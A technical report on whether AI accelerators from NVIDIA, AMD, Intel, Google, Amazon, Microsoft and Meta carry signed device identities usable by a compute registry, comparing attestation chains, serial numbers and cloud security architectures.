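These cards mostly run finished AI models, which is called inference, and some also handle graphics. The A10 belongs to the same Ampere generation as the A100, but that alone does not give it the A100's identity. Microsoft describes APM only on the A100, where it protects a region of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips next to the GPU. The A10 uses a different type of memory, and neither Microsoft account suggests that APM ever ran on it.

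The L4 and L40S belong to the Ada Lovelace generation, which NVIDIA sold alongside Hopper. Neither appears in the confidential computing release notes. NVIDIA's *Where AI and Graphics Converge* calls the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition the first "universal" GPU with confidential computing. NVIDIA also called the L40S "universal", so the L40S presumably lacks the feature.

A card without confidential computing could still contain a key that customers can't access, which NVIDIA might use in its factory or to authenticate cards returned for repair. The public documents show only that owners have no published way to get a certificate or signature from the cards.

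### Server and workstation cards built on Blackwell

There is good evidence that the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition has a signed device identity. The August 2025 release notes announced support for confidential computing on this card and gave the required firmware version. NVIDIA (2025) marks the feature as "Supported" in the card's datasheet, and NVIDIA's *Compatibility* specifies driver version R580 or later for attestation. The card must therefore have a device certificate, although NVIDIA's documents do not describe its key or certificate chain.

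The datasheet lists "Secure boot with root of trust" separately from confidential computing. If another card's datasheet lists only secure boot, that suggests the card protects its firmware, which is step 2. Only the confidential computing line implies a certificate.

NVIDIA launched the Server Edition along with two desktop versions, the Workstation Edition and the lower-power Max-Q Workstation Edition. Neither desktop version is in the release notes. At least one developer has followed NVIDIA's deployment guide on a Workstation Edition without success, though the wrong driver or processor could also have caused the failure. NVIDIA's fleet software supports attestation on Blackwell, but NVIDIA offers the software for data-centre GPUs, so it does not show whether the desktop cards support attestation.

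The RTX 6000D is another doubtful case. NVIDIA's notes for a recent data-centre driver, *Version 595.71.05(Linux)/596.36(Windows)*, place it in the Blackwell family. It is missing from the August 2025 list of GPUs that support confidential computing, but it may have come out too late to be included.

### Silicon, fuses or firmware

NVIDIA's attestation guide requires the right GPU generation and a "GPU SKU that supports Confidential Computing", where SKU means an individual product as sold. Two cards from the same generation can therefore differ in whether they meet the requirements.

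Missing circuits might explain why the A100 never got full confidential computing, but not why its certificate is inaccessible. Full confidential computing needs hardware that the A100 lacks, such as engines that encrypt data as they copy it out of the GPU. NVIDIA's engineers requested these features late in the H100's development, and no update can add them to an older chip. A signed identity needs only a protected key and a processor that can sign with it, and Microsoft's account implies that the A100 has both.

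NVIDIA may not have burned a key into the fuses of a cheaper product at the factory. Such a card would have no identity, even if it used the same chip design as a card that has one. A later software update could make the card generate a key, but NVIDIA would have no factory record linking that key to the card.

Finally, the key may be present but unusable because the firmware or driver does not support it. *Nvidia Hopper H100*, by the confidential computing software company Edgeless Systems, notes that the H100 reached the market in late 2022 but that software support arrived only in July 2023. For more than half a year, customers had no supported way to use the keys fused into their GPUs. NVIDIA ships both an open-source and a proprietary Linux driver, and confidential computing works only with the open-source one.

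The RTX 5090 shows how hard it is to tell these causes apart from outside. It uses the same GB202 chip design as the RTX PRO 6000, with fewer processing cores enabled. The design can evidently hold an identity, since the PRO 6000 Server Edition has one. The 5090 must therefore differ in what NVIDIA did at the factory or in what its firmware allows, unless NVIDIA also disables the relevant circuits on gaming chips.

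Outsiders have few ways to find out whether these chips have a device key. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), a security analysis of NVIDIA's confidential computing design, reports that most of the components are closed, either inside the GPU or available only as compiled programs. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists an error for GPUs whose architecture "is not supported", but the message would be the same whether the chip had no key or the software simply wasn't written to request it.

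Whether a card has a key matters for policy. An update might make an existing key usable, but a card made without one can't be registered reliably unless somebody gets hold of it.

### What identifies a gaming GPU

Without a certificate, a registry would have to rely on the numbers that a gaming GPU already has.

The serial number is usually printed on a label on the card, and anyone can peel off the label or print a new one. The number identifies the card as a whole, and a workshop can move the GPU chip to another board. Many gaming cards come from companies such as Asus and MSI, which buy the GPU chip from NVIDIA and assign their own serial numbers, so a registry would need to record the brand as well.

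NVIDIA's driver also reports a UUID (universally unique identifier). It normally stays the same when the owner reinstalls the software or moves the card to another computer, so it is useful for tracking equipment. Like a serial number read by software, it is easy to falsify. NVIDIA publishes the source code for part of the driver, so a competent programmer could build a version that reports any UUID.

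Early versions of NVIDIA's attestation results also included the GPU's UUID, alongside the outcome of a signature check that gave readers some reason to believe a real NVIDIA GPU had responded. The UUID of an RTX 4090 comes with no such check.

The PCI device ID tells the computer which model of card is in the slot, so every card of that model has the same one. In *GPU authenticity*, a buyer found that two second-hand H100 PCIe cards reported 0x2330, the code for a different version of the H100, instead of the documented 0x2331. The cards also had a warranty sticker over one screw that the buyer had not seen on other cards. The buyer could not tell from these signs whether the cards were counterfeit or refurbished. An H100 has a cryptographic check that could settle whether the GPU is genuine, but gaming GPUs have no documented equivalent.

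Changing the numbers stored on the card is harder than changing what the software reports, and the difficulty varies between models. A dishonest owner rarely needs to change the stored numbers, though, because a remote registry receives only what the software reports.

These identifiers are still useful when owners are honest. A company can use them to find a missing card, and a registry can use them to spot clerical errors, such as two sites reporting the same UUID.

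### Gaming GPUs in AI servers

Small companies, universities and hobbyists use gaming GPUs for AI because they offer a lot of computing power for the price. NVIDIA's licence for its gaming drivers excludes most data-centre use, which discourages large cloud companies from using them.

China has had a stronger reason to use them. US export rules announced in October 2023 covered the RTX 4090, and NVIDIA responded with a slower version for the Chinese market, the RTX 4090 D. The trade press has since described Chinese workshops that move the GPU chips from RTX 4090s to new boards with coolers suited to crowded servers. Some also double the memory from 24 to 48 gigabytes. There are no reliable counts of these cards. Rebuilding also defeats a registry that relies on serial numbers, because the chip keeps working without its original board and label.

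Gaming GPUs matter much less for the largest training runs, partly because they have less memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs 140 gigabytes. That fits on two H100s with 80 gigabytes each, but takes six standard RTX 4090s or five RTX 5090s with 32 gigabytes each. Training needs several times more memory, because the software also stores intermediate results and a running history of its adjustments to each parameter.

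The bigger problem is communication between GPUs. When thousands of them train one model, they constantly exchange results, and slow links leave them idle. An H100 in a large server can send about 450 gigabytes per second over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. The RTX 4090 and 5090 have no NVLink, and a 4090 sends data through the computer's ordinary expansion slot at about 32 gigabytes per second, roughly a fourteenth of the H100's rate. A developer can still link many gaming cards for a smaller training run, or serve users by running a separate copy of a small model on each card, which requires little communication between cards.

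A registry meant to catch the largest training runs could therefore leave out gaming GPUs with little loss. The A100 is a more serious gap. It has NVLink and up to 80 gigabytes of memory, so developers can combine A100s in large clusters, and outsiders have no documented way to check which A100 they are communicating with.

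## AMD Instinct and Intel Gaudi accelerators

AMD's Instinct GPUs are the main competitors to NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs. AMD says its two newest Instinct series have security features that depend on a device identity, but it documents no way for an outsider to get or check a GPU's certificate. It already runs a public certificate service for its server processors.

| Product | Highest step with evidence | Quality of the evidence |
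|---|---|---|
| AMD MI250 | Probably 2 | Inference from how AMD's GPUs load firmware |
| AMD MI300X, MI325X | Probably 2 | The same inference |
| AMD MI350 series | 3, probably 4 | One sentence in AMD's datasheet |
| AMD MI455X (MI400 series) | Probably 4 | Inference from features that AMD claims |
| AMD server processors, for comparison | 5 | Public service that outsiders have used |
| Intel Gaudi | Possibly 4 | A request defined in Intel's Linux driver |
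| Cerebras, Groq | Unknown | None either way |

### The certificate service for AMD's server processors

AMD built its Key Distribution Service (KDS) for SEV-SNP, a feature of its server processors that encrypts a virtual machine's memory. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) covers the Milan, Genoa, Siena and Turin processor families. Its first public edition dates from October 2021.

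The chain consists of AMD's root certificate, an intermediate certificate and the chip's own certificate. The first two are specific to a product family, although Siena uses Genoa's, and they last 25 years. The chip's certificate lasts seven. AMD confirms that it creates the chip's certificate when it is requested and doesn't store a copy. It dates the certificate a day early so that a customer whose clock runs slow doesn't reject it.

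The key in that certificate is "versioned", meaning it depends on the chip's firmware as well as the chip itself. A security update gives the processor a new key, which needs a new certificate. The hardware ID stays the same, and AMD writes it into a custom field of every certificate for that chip, so a registry of these processors should use the ID to recognise them. The standard name and serial number fields can't distinguish the chips, because AMD sets them to SEV-VCEK and zero for every chip.

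Customers can also fetch certificates for firmware that AMD hasn't released yet, so that updates aren't delayed while they get new certificates. AMD must therefore be able to calculate the future public keys of a chip it sold years ago, so it almost certainly keeps a copy of the secret from which the chip derives its keys, or something equivalent. A registry that relied on AMD's service would have to trust AMD to protect those secrets, since anyone who stole one could impersonate the chip. NVIDIA, by contrast, says it destroys its copies of the H100's private keys.

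The service's product list includes no Instinct GPUs. This is weak evidence for the MI350 series, which AMD released a few months after the January 2025 edition, but the MI300X had been on sale for over a year by then. The specification covers only the processors' memory encryption, so AMD could run a separate service for GPUs, though its MI350X datasheet and MI455X white paper mention none.

### What AMD claims for the MI350 series

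AMD's claim of device identity for the MI350 series is half a sentence in its May 2025 MI350X datasheet. Right after mentioning secure boot and secure updates, AMD writes that "Platform-Level DICE Identity & Attestation verifies GPU authenticity".

DICE starts from a secret built into the device, so if AMD follows the standard, each device is at least on step 3. Verifying authenticity also requires AMD to vouch for the key, normally with a certificate. AMD could instead keep a private list of public keys and check devices against it for its customers. The datasheet doesn't specify whether AMD does either, and it doesn't identify a signer or include a procedure for checking.

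"Platform-Level" is ambiguous too. In its white paper on the MI350's architecture, AMD uses "platform" for a baseboard with eight GPUs. The identity might therefore belong to a security component on the baseboard that represents all eight GPUs. A registry would then have one certificate for eight chips, and an owner could replace a GPU without changing the certificate.

The MI350P, an add-in card version of the GPU, is evidence against that reading. AMD uses the same phrase in its marketing for this card, which has no eight-GPU baseboard, so the identity should belong to the card or the GPU itself. But the marketing department may have copied the wording from the earlier datasheet. The architecture white paper, where an engineer would look for an explanation, doesn't mention DICE, SPDM or attestation in its main text.

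According to the datasheet, the check is meant to prevent unauthorized access. This suggests that the intended verifier is the data centre's operator, who wants to keep counterfeit or tampered GPUs out of its servers. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes open designs for data-centre hardware, describes such a system in its device identity specification. A device ships with a key pair that its maker endorses, and another party may later issue its own certificate for the same identity. An operator could use this later certificate to recognise its own hardware. A registry that doesn't trust the operator would need the maker's endorsement, along with AMD's root certificate to verify it.

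AMD may well give that root certificate to large customers under a confidentiality agreement. Publishing it would take little work. Solidigm, which makes solid-state drives for data centres, has a web page with its attestation root certificate in three file formats, a fingerprint for checking the download, and instructions for requesting a drive's measurements over SPDM. A buyer can use that page to check a Solidigm drive, but there is no comparable page for the MI350X in the same server.

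A server with Instinct GPUs may still return a valid certificate chain to an AMD root, but that chain identifies the server's processor, not its GPUs. AMD recommends combining the MI350P with its EPYC 9005 (Turin) processors for "Confidential AI", and the certificate service covers those processors.

### The MI455X

AMD gives the launch date of the MI455X, the first of the MI400 series, as 23 July 2026, but xpu.pub's *Ain't Too Proud* (2026) reported on 5 August that shipments would start later that quarter. Even if AMD kept to this schedule, few MI455X GPUs can be in service yet. The MI430X, a version for scientific computing and government-backed AI projects, should ship in the first half of 2027, according to *AMD Instinct 455X targets Nvidia's Rubin directly* (Peddie, 2026).

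In its white paper on the chip, AMD claims a silicon root of trust, support for SPDM, and a trusted execution environment with Trusted I/O. The root of trust and SPDM support don't establish a signed identity, because a root of trust may do no more than check firmware, and a device can support SPDM without having a certificate. AMD also says SPDM prevents "the use of untrusted firmware", but that is the job of secure boot.

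Trusted I/O is much better evidence. It is AMD's name for a way of letting a virtual machine with encrypted memory share that memory with an attached device. AMD (2023) described the processor's side of it in a white paper, which relies on an industry standard called TDISP. The sequence is roughly as follows:

1. The processor's security firmware opens an encrypted SPDM connection to the device.
2. It locks the device's configuration, so that the server's operator can't change it during the check.
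3. The virtual machine receives the device's certificate chain, which identifies the device and its manufacturer, along with a report of its firmware measurements.
4. The virtual machine decides whether to trust the device. If it does, the device can read and write the protected memory directly.

A GPU without a certificate chain would fail at step 3 of this sequence, so if the MI455X supports Trusted I/O as AMD says, it very probably has a device certificate. Customers must also have some way to get AMD's root certificate for these GPUs, because otherwise the virtual machine couldn't tell a real chain from a forged one.

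This is still an inference from a product claim. AMD's white paper on the MI455X doesn't describe the GPU's key or name the issuer of its certificate, and the 2023 paper presents its descriptions as goals that products may not meet. In the launch announcement for the MI400 series, AMD (2026) mentions secure boot and encrypted links between GPUs, but not a device identity.

Customers also need software that passes the certificate from the device to whoever is checking it. Linux, which most AI servers run, had no settled way to do this in 2025. In *PCI device authentication & encryption*, Kardashevskiy and Poirier (2025) proposed reopening the previous year's discussion among Linux developers to find out whether an earlier agreement on how the kernel should hand over attestation data still held, and which of two designs to build first. Kardashevskiy works for AMD, so the company was at least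 preparing the software.

### The MI250, MI300X and MI325X

AMD released these three GPUs before it claimed DICE support. The MI325X is an MI300X with more and faster memory, so the two probably have the same security hardware.

AMD's GPUs contain a small AMD Secure Processor, which loads the GPU's firmware and checks AMD's signature on it (step 2). The Secure Processor would be a natural place for a device key, and AMD's server processors use such a key to sign their attestation reports. But the presence of a Secure Processor in a GPU doesn't show that AMD put a unique secret there or certified it.

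The nearest thing to evidence of a signed device identity in the MI300X is a Microsoft post about security reviews of data-centre hardware. Microsoft reports that AMD was one of the first companies to try publishing a short independent audit of the MI300X, and that AMD co-founded Caliptra, an open design for an on-chip root of trust. An audit can find firmware flaws but doesn't give each chip a certificate, and Microsoft doesn't say that the MI300X contains Caliptra. AMD's other publications on the security of these GPUs include bulletins about vulnerabilities and fixes, and a device identity wouldn't normally be announced there.

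A registry should therefore treat these GPUs like the A100, as having no usable certificate, unless someone extracts a certificate chain from one.

### Whether an update could add an identity

AMD can change the software on GPUs already in service. AMD (2025) lists fixes for the MI250, MI300A and MI300X that it delivered through releases of ROCm, its GPU computing software, and through other updates. AMD was still publishing firmware release notes for the MI300X in May 2026 (AMD, 2026).

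A firmware update could be enough if AMD gave each MI300X its own secret at the factory and kept a record of it. The new firmware could derive a signing key from the secret, and AMD could use its records to issue certificates, as it does for its server processors years after their sale. The GPUs could stay in their servers. Without such a record, AMD couldn't tell whether a newly generated key came from a real GPU, just as NVIDIA couldn't for a card made without a key.

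AMD would also have to be willing to add a new identity system to these GPUs. CIRCL's *CVE-2024-21950* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability database run by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, describes a flaw in the remote management firmware of the MI300X and MI300A. A privileged attacker could use it to read a limited part of memory. The entry lists AMD's response for both products as "No fix planned". The flaw may be too minor to justify a fix, but a company that leaves it open is unlikely to add an identity system to the same GPUs unless a large customer or a government demands one.

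An identity added this way would be only as secure as the Secure Processor that holds the key. In a bulletin on its graphics products, AMD (2026) disclosed a flaw that could let a malicious program running on the Secure Processor read and write the core of its operating system. An attacker who exploited this flaw might copy a device key or make the processor sign with it. AMD's server processors are partly protected because their keys change with security updates, so a registry can refuse signatures made with old keys.

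### Intel Gaudi, Cerebras and Groq

Intel's Gaudi accelerators come from Habana Labs, which Intel bought in 2019. Gaudi's open-source Linux driver defines a request for an attestation report on the chip's boot process. A program supplies a nonce and receives the measurements, a signature, the matching public key, and a certificate for the signing key. These are the elements of a signed identity, so Gaudi may be on step 4.

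The driver's definition of the request doesn't name the certificate's issuer. It uses terms from the Trusted Platform Module, a standard security chip found in many computers, so the key may be in a separate component on the card. If so, an operator could in principle move it to another card. The definition also doesn't show that every Gaudi model in service answers the request. Anyone with a Gaudi could check whether their card answers, and who issued its certificate, by sending a nonce and reading the issuer's name in the certificate. To reach step 5, Intel would also need to publish a root certificate for checking the chain.

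It is unknown whether chips from Cerebras and Groq, two American start-ups, have device keys. A registry could do without keys more easily for Cerebras than for most makers because each Cerebras processor, a single piece of silicon about 21 centimetres wide, comes built into its own large cabinet, and an inspector could count the cabinets.

Groq's first-generation chips each have about 230 megabytes of memory, so a 140-gigabyte model needs more than 600 of them. A registry would probably list Groq's hardware by rack, since no single chip can run a large model.

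## Google TPUs, Amazon Trainium and other cloud companies' own chips

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design AI chips mainly for their own data centres. Google has Tensor Processing Units (TPUs); Amazon has Trainium, mostly for training models, and Inferentia, for running them; Microsoft has Maia; and Meta has the Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA). These chips provide a substantial share of the world's AI computing power. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have published much more about the identity of the servers around their chips than about the identity of the chips themselves.

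| Chip | Identity documented for the server | Identity documented for the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | Titan security chip with factory keys, which Google checks itself | A built-in root of trust with a unique key, described for TPUs in general |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | Signed statement about a rented machine's software, which customers can check | None in Amazon's description of that statement |
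| Microsoft Maia | Cerberus security chip with a Microsoft certificate, described for Azure in general | No published statement found |
| Meta MTIA | Not assessed | Not assessed |

A TPU may be on step 4 of the scale, where the maker has issued a certificate for the chip's own key. Nothing in these documents shows that any of the chips reaches step 5, where an outsider can obtain the certificate and check it.

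### Why the makers publish so little

NVIDIA gives customers certificates and checking software because its GPUs usually pass through a server manufacturer and a cloud company before a customer rents them.

Google designs the TPUs in its data centres, owns them throughout, installs them, runs the buildings and writes the software that assigns work to them. Customers rent time on them. When Google needs to tell one TPU from another, for instance to find a faulty one, it can use its own records. Amazon is in the same position with Trainium, and Microsoft with Maia.

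We would therefore expect these companies to say nothing about certificates whether or not their chips have keys. Their silence would be stronger evidence against a signed identity if they sold chips to outside buyers, as NVIDIA and AMD do.

### How Google checks its own machines

Google uses signed identities inside its data centres. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024) describes servers with several roots of trust, each responsible for one part of the machine, such as the main processor or a network card. Google recommends that each root of trust have its own signing key and a certificate chain leading back to its manufacturer, following the DICE pattern. The chain includes the root of trust's serial number and a measurement of its firmware.

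Before Google gives a server any work, it checks the server roughly like this:

1. When technicians assemble or repair the server, Google's control software records which roots of trust it should contain.
2. The control software writes a signed policy that describes the expected hardware and software, and stores it on the server.
3. The job scheduler, the program that assigns work, fetches the policy. It checks the signature and confirms from its own copy of the revocation list that the policy is still valid.
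4. The scheduler sends nonces to the server. The management controller passes each request to the right root of trust and returns the signed replies.
5. The scheduler compares the hardware identities, firmware and measurements with the policy.
6. If they match, the server receives short-lived credentials and can start work. If they don't, Google's repair system gets an alert and tries to reinstall the server's software.

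The policy resembles an entry in a certificate-based registry. For each root of trust, it contains the root certificate, a globally unique hardware identity, and the part's position in the server. The control software updates these records when technicians swap parts. An inspectorate with a copy of the records and a connection to the servers could repeat the check with its own nonces.

Google has contributed to Redfish, a standard for managing servers remotely, so that a verifier elsewhere can request a part's measurements over SPDM through the server's management controller. The verifier would not have to trust the controller, which only carries messages.

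The inspectorate would have to expect failures on honest machines. Google reports that most of its failed checks come from bugs in software rollouts.

Google's description gives a main processor and a network card as examples but doesn't mention TPUs. A TPU might have its own root of trust and its own entry in the policy, or the policy might cover only the server the TPU is attached to.

### Titan on the board and Caliptra in the chip

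Google's documents mention two kinds of root of trust that could identify a TPU. One is Titan, a separate security chip. According to Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* (2025), Google installs Titan on servers, network equipment and other data-centre peripherals, and uses it to identify and measure the platform. The chip sits between the memory that stores the startup firmware and the components that run it, such as the main processor and the management controller.

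A Titan certificate identifies the Titan chip and, through it, the board the chip is on, so the certificate would stay valid if a technician replaced the server's accelerators.

The other is Caliptra, an open design for an on-chip root of trust that AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA developed. Microsoft's *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security* describes it as a reusable block for processors, GPUs and accelerators. The specification, published by the industry group CHIPS Alliance, requires a Caliptra chip to sign its measurements with keys rooted in a secret unique to that chip. A TPU containing Caliptra would therefore be on at least step 3, and on step 4 if Google certified the key.

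Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024) explains why an on-chip root of trust is better than an external one. An attacker can get around an external root of trust by tampering with the slow connection between it and the processor, which is much harder when both are on the same chip. An on-chip root of trust is also better for a registry, because nobody can move a built-in key to another accelerator without first extracting it.

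It is less clear whether TPUs contain Caliptra. Google writes that Caliptra helps build trust in the firmware of "CPUs, GPUs, and TPUs". This statement is the most direct public evidence that any TPU has an identity of its own, but Google doesn't say which generations have it. Google's summary of benefits mentions only processors and GPUs as examples, and elsewhere Google describes Caliptra as providing an identity and measurements for the motherboard.

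Caliptra dates from 2022, so the TPUs Google installed before then can't contain it. Chips take years to design, so the TPUs that followed in 2023 probably don't either. If Google's statement describes hardware already in use, it most likely applies to Trillium, the sixth generation, or to later generations.

### Private AI Compute

Google runs at least one attested service on TPUs. Its *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a system that uses Gemini models to answer requests from phones, which might include messages or screen contents, while keeping users' data private, even from Google. The system's main processors use AMD's encrypted virtual machines, which have their own attestation. The models run on what Google calls a hardened TPU platform.

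Google extended its Titanium security architecture to TPU hardware with Trillium, partly to meet this service's needs. Google describes the result as "comparable to" a typical trusted execution environment, the protected area that confidential computing creates. Administrators can't log in to these machines, even in an emergency.

The security firm NCC Group reviewed the system for Google. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on it, and the architecture review covered the TPU platform. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, explain how a phone decides to trust the service:

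1. The phone's software already contains a public key for the service's front-end servers.
2. The matching private key is in Keystore, a Google system that uses keys on behalf of other servers without handing them over.
3. Keystore decrypts the phone's messages only for a server with a valid token from Borg Prime, Google's central system for assigning work.
4. Borg Prime issues the token only after checking the server's attestation report.
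5. The front-end server opens an encrypted connection to the next server. Each checks the other's credentials, and so on along the chain to the TPU platform.

The phone therefore never receives a certificate from an individual chip. It confirms that a server approved by Google has answered. All the front-end servers rely on the same long-term key, so the phone can't distinguish between them. It also has no direct contact with the TPU platform.

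The attestation inside Google's network does identify hardware, and Google anchors it in keys that it installs in the factory and binds to Titan. It covers the software from the first changeable startup code to the operating system. Google's diagram of the chain labels the TPU platform with Titan and the other servers with the name of AMD's technology. Neither Google nor Anderson and colleagues describe a signature by the TPU itself.

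This is good evidence that Google can identify the machines in which these TPUs work, but weak evidence about the TPUs themselves.

Google plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence that phones and servers exchange. It says the aim is to confirm that the servers run only programs it has endorsed. A registry would also need the unique hardware identity in that evidence, but Google could remove it from the inspected version and still meet its aim. For now, Google publishes fingerprints of the programs in a public ledger, which lets outsiders compare software but not hardware.

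Anderson and colleagues conclude that users' data is well protected from malicious insiders, but not from a decision by Google as a whole. Google designed the TPU hardware and controls Borg Prime, so it could have Borg Prime issue a fraudulent token. They consider this unavoidable, since somebody has to build the hardware that processes the data. This dependence on Google is a bigger problem for a registry, which would be checking Google's own declarations about its chips.

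### Apple's ledger of Google hardware

Apple went further than Google's own service in letting outsiders check the hardware. Its Private Cloud Compute handles requests too demanding for an iPhone, and until 2026 it ran only on Apple's own chips. In June 2026, Apple began extending it to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the service, to which Apple can add entries but from which nobody can delete them undetected.

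The closest thing to a certificate-based registry in these companies' documents is a verifiable list that a customer keeps, with the owner's cooperation, of hardware in a data centre it doesn't own. Apple doesn't describe the individual entries, so it isn't clear whether each one contains a device certificate.

The service does not appear to use TPUs, even though Google's Gemini technology helped produce the models. Apple lists NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors and Google's Titan chip. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), Google's account of the same project, specifies Blackwell GPUs.

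Neither company explains the choice of NVIDIA GPUs over TPUs. One possible reason is Apple's rule that attestation of any component that could leak users' data if compromised must rest on at least two roots of trust from independent suppliers. NVIDIA's and Google's roots of trust would together meet this rule, but a TPU and a Titan chip both come from Google. Apple may also have chosen NVIDIA for its software or because enough GPUs were available. The choice is therefore only weak evidence that TPUs lack an identity that outsiders can check.

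Google Cloud gives ordinary customers instructions for attesting NVIDIA GPUs in confidential virtual machines, but Google's published accounts of Titan, Titanium and Private AI Compute contain no such instructions for TPUs.

### TPUs in data centres that Google doesn't own

Renting out TPUs through its cloud, as Google has done for years, doesn't affect how it identifies them, because customers only get remote access and the chips stay in Google's buildings under Google's software. Placing TPUs in other companies' data centres would change much more. In late 2025, news outlets reported that Google was negotiating such arrangements, with Meta among the possible customers.

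Google's published security design assumes that Google runs the site. Google lists the physical security of its data centres among the protections for Private AI Compute, and its machine policies depend on control software that is notified of every repair. In another company's building, a technician could move a TPU board to a different server without Google's records changing, unless the contract gave Google continued control over the machines.

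The new owner would also want a certificate for itself, to check that the boards delivered were the ones it ordered and that nobody had tampered with them on the way. If the chips have keys, Google could give the buyer a root certificate and a way to challenge each TPU. But it might do so under a confidentiality agreement, in which case outsiders would be no better off.

A certificate would also be more useful to a registry after a sale. When Google certifies a TPU in its own data centre, it is vouching for the same stock the registry is checking. It could leave some chips out or, in principle, certify keys that belong to no chip. Once another company owns the TPU, the registry can compare Google's sales records with the owner's declaration, much as with NVIDIA's GPUs.

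Selling TPUs to customers would also increase the need for a reliable identity, because customers could resell or export them, while TPUs that never leave Google's buildings are hard to smuggle.

### Amazon's Nitro system

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud company, protects its Trainium and Inferentia servers with the Nitro System, the same hardware and software that it uses for its other rented machines. Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, divides it into three parts:

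- Nitro Cards, which handle storage and networking separately from the main processor
- the Nitro Hypervisor, a small program that runs customers' virtual machines
- the Nitro Security Chip, the server's hardware root of trust, which protects the firmware from unauthorised changes

AWS says the system gives its staff no way to access the machines that customers rent. This claim is about customers' data, and it could be true even if a server cannot prove which chips it contains.

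Customers have been able to check part of a machine for themselves since September 2025, when AWS (2025) launched attestation for instances, its name for rented virtual machines. Companies could already lock their own administrators out of an instance, but had no way to verify that a particular instance was set up like that. The check works as follows:

1. The customer builds a disk image from which the instance will start and records its reference measurements.
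2. As the instance starts, a virtual security chip called NitroTPM records hashes of the software.
3. The hypervisor signs an attestation document that contains these hashes.
4. The customer, or the AWS service that stores the customer's encryption keys, compares the hashes with the reference measurements. The key service can refuse to release a key if they differ.

People outside AWS can also check the attestation document. AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document* describes how, for customers who use another company's key service and must write their own software for this.

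The hashes are in numbered registers, which AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* lists. Three are important for this check. Register 4 covers the startup programs, register 7 the secure boot policy, and register 12 the command line given to the startup program. Registers 0 and 1 would normally cover the earliest firmware, but their values are constant so that AWS can update that firmware without breaking customers' checks. Customers therefore can't use these two registers to detect a change in the firmware.

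None of the 18 listed registers is for an accelerator. AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* defines the feature as proof that an instance runs only trusted software, drivers and startup processes. The measurements may include the accelerator's driver, but every instance started from the same image has the same driver, so its hash doesn't show which Trainium chip is attached. The operating system and applications can use some of the registers. A customer's program could record a chip's serial number there, but the number would be only as reliable as the source the program read it from.

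An instance also doesn't reliably identify a physical chip. It is a virtual machine, and a customer who stops and restarts it may get different hardware under the same name. AWS's own hypervisor signs the document. That works for a customer worried about its own administrators, but a registry would be relying on the company whose hardware it wanted to check.

The missing register doesn't show whether Trainium has a key, because the attestation document describes the instance, whatever identity the accelerator may have. The list also has no place for the device certificates of the H100 GPUs in AWS's P5 instances, which run on Nitro too.

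There is one hint that newer Trainium chips have their own keys. In April 2024, AWS announced a plan to keep customers' data encrypted all the way to the accelerator, on Trainium2 and on instances with NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. AWS said both chips offer secure communication between devices. To send encrypted data to a particular chip, the sender needs a key that only that chip can use, and on NVIDIA's GPUs the device certificate shows which chip the key belongs to. But AWS could have used another method, such as having the Nitro hardware give both ends a temporary key, which would protect the data without creating a permanent identity.

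Later accounts don't show whether the Trainium part of the plan was carried out. DEV Community's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a summary of a conference talk, credits instance attestation with strengthening isolation for GPU and AI accelerator instances. Wilson's 2026 timeline of Nitro features includes instance attestation but nothing specific to accelerators.

### Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA

Microsoft has published more about the security of its servers than about that of Maia. Microsoft's *Project Cerberus* describes a security chip with a unique identity and a certificate chain that leads to Microsoft's own certificate authority. Cerberus can check the firmware of the server and its peripherals, but its certificate identifies the Cerberus chip itself. Xu and Ramakrishnan's (2024) slides on the first Maia chip, the Maia 100, list built-in network encryption with AES-GCM, which, like the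 V100's firmware check, involves no public key for Microsoft to certify. ServeTheHome's *Microsoft MAIA 100 AI Accelerator for Azure*, a report on the same talk, mentions "confidential compute capabilities" without explaining them. On NVIDIA's GPUs, such a feature would imply a certificate, but a brief mention in a trade report isn't enough to assume the same of Maia. *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture* (Dighe and Levin, 2026) covers the next chip's arithmetic, memory and networking at length but doesn't mention a root of trust or attestation. Microsoft helped design Caliptra and could have built it into Maia, but hasn't announced that it did. Meta uses MTIA in its own services and doesn't rent it out, so it has had even less reason to publish a certificate. The table lists MTIA as not assessed, which leaves open whether it has a key.

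### Chip identities or only server identities

The evidence fits two different situations, and a registry would have to handle them differently.

One possibility is that the chips already have signed identities that only their owners use. Google's practice makes this plausible. It compares each root of trust with a unique hardware identity before giving a server work, and it lists TPUs among the chips Caliptra is meant for. Microsoft, which also helped design Caliptra, gives its Cerberus chips certificates. A company that has built this for its servers might well extend it to its most expensive chips.

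A registry could then use the existing keys if the owner cooperated. Google, for instance, would give the registry its root certificate and a list of device certificates, and let the registry's nonces reach the chips. That might need new software, but nobody would have to replace or open a chip. The registry would still need inspectors to look for undeclared chips.

In the other situation, only the servers have identities. The attested services that Google and Amazon describe in detail fit this better, since the documented keys belong to Google's Titan and Amazon's Nitro Hypervisor. A registry could then recognise a server, but the owner could remove and sell its accelerators and the server would still pass its checks. Enrolling accelerators through their host server would need some additional way to tie them to it.

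Whether these chips carry their own signed identities probably varies by company and chip generation. Trillium and later TPUs are the most likely to have them, because Google extended its security architecture to TPU hardware with Trillium. Most earlier TPUs probably depend on their servers for identity. The public evidence doesn't favour either possibility for Trainium and Maia.

The chips' owners could settle the question at little cost. Google already pays outside auditors to review its TPU platform and could ask them to confirm which TPU generations can sign a nonce with a key of their own. Amazon could have the same test done on Trainium. Until then, a registry should treat these chips like the A100 and ask the companies, since their engineers know the answer.

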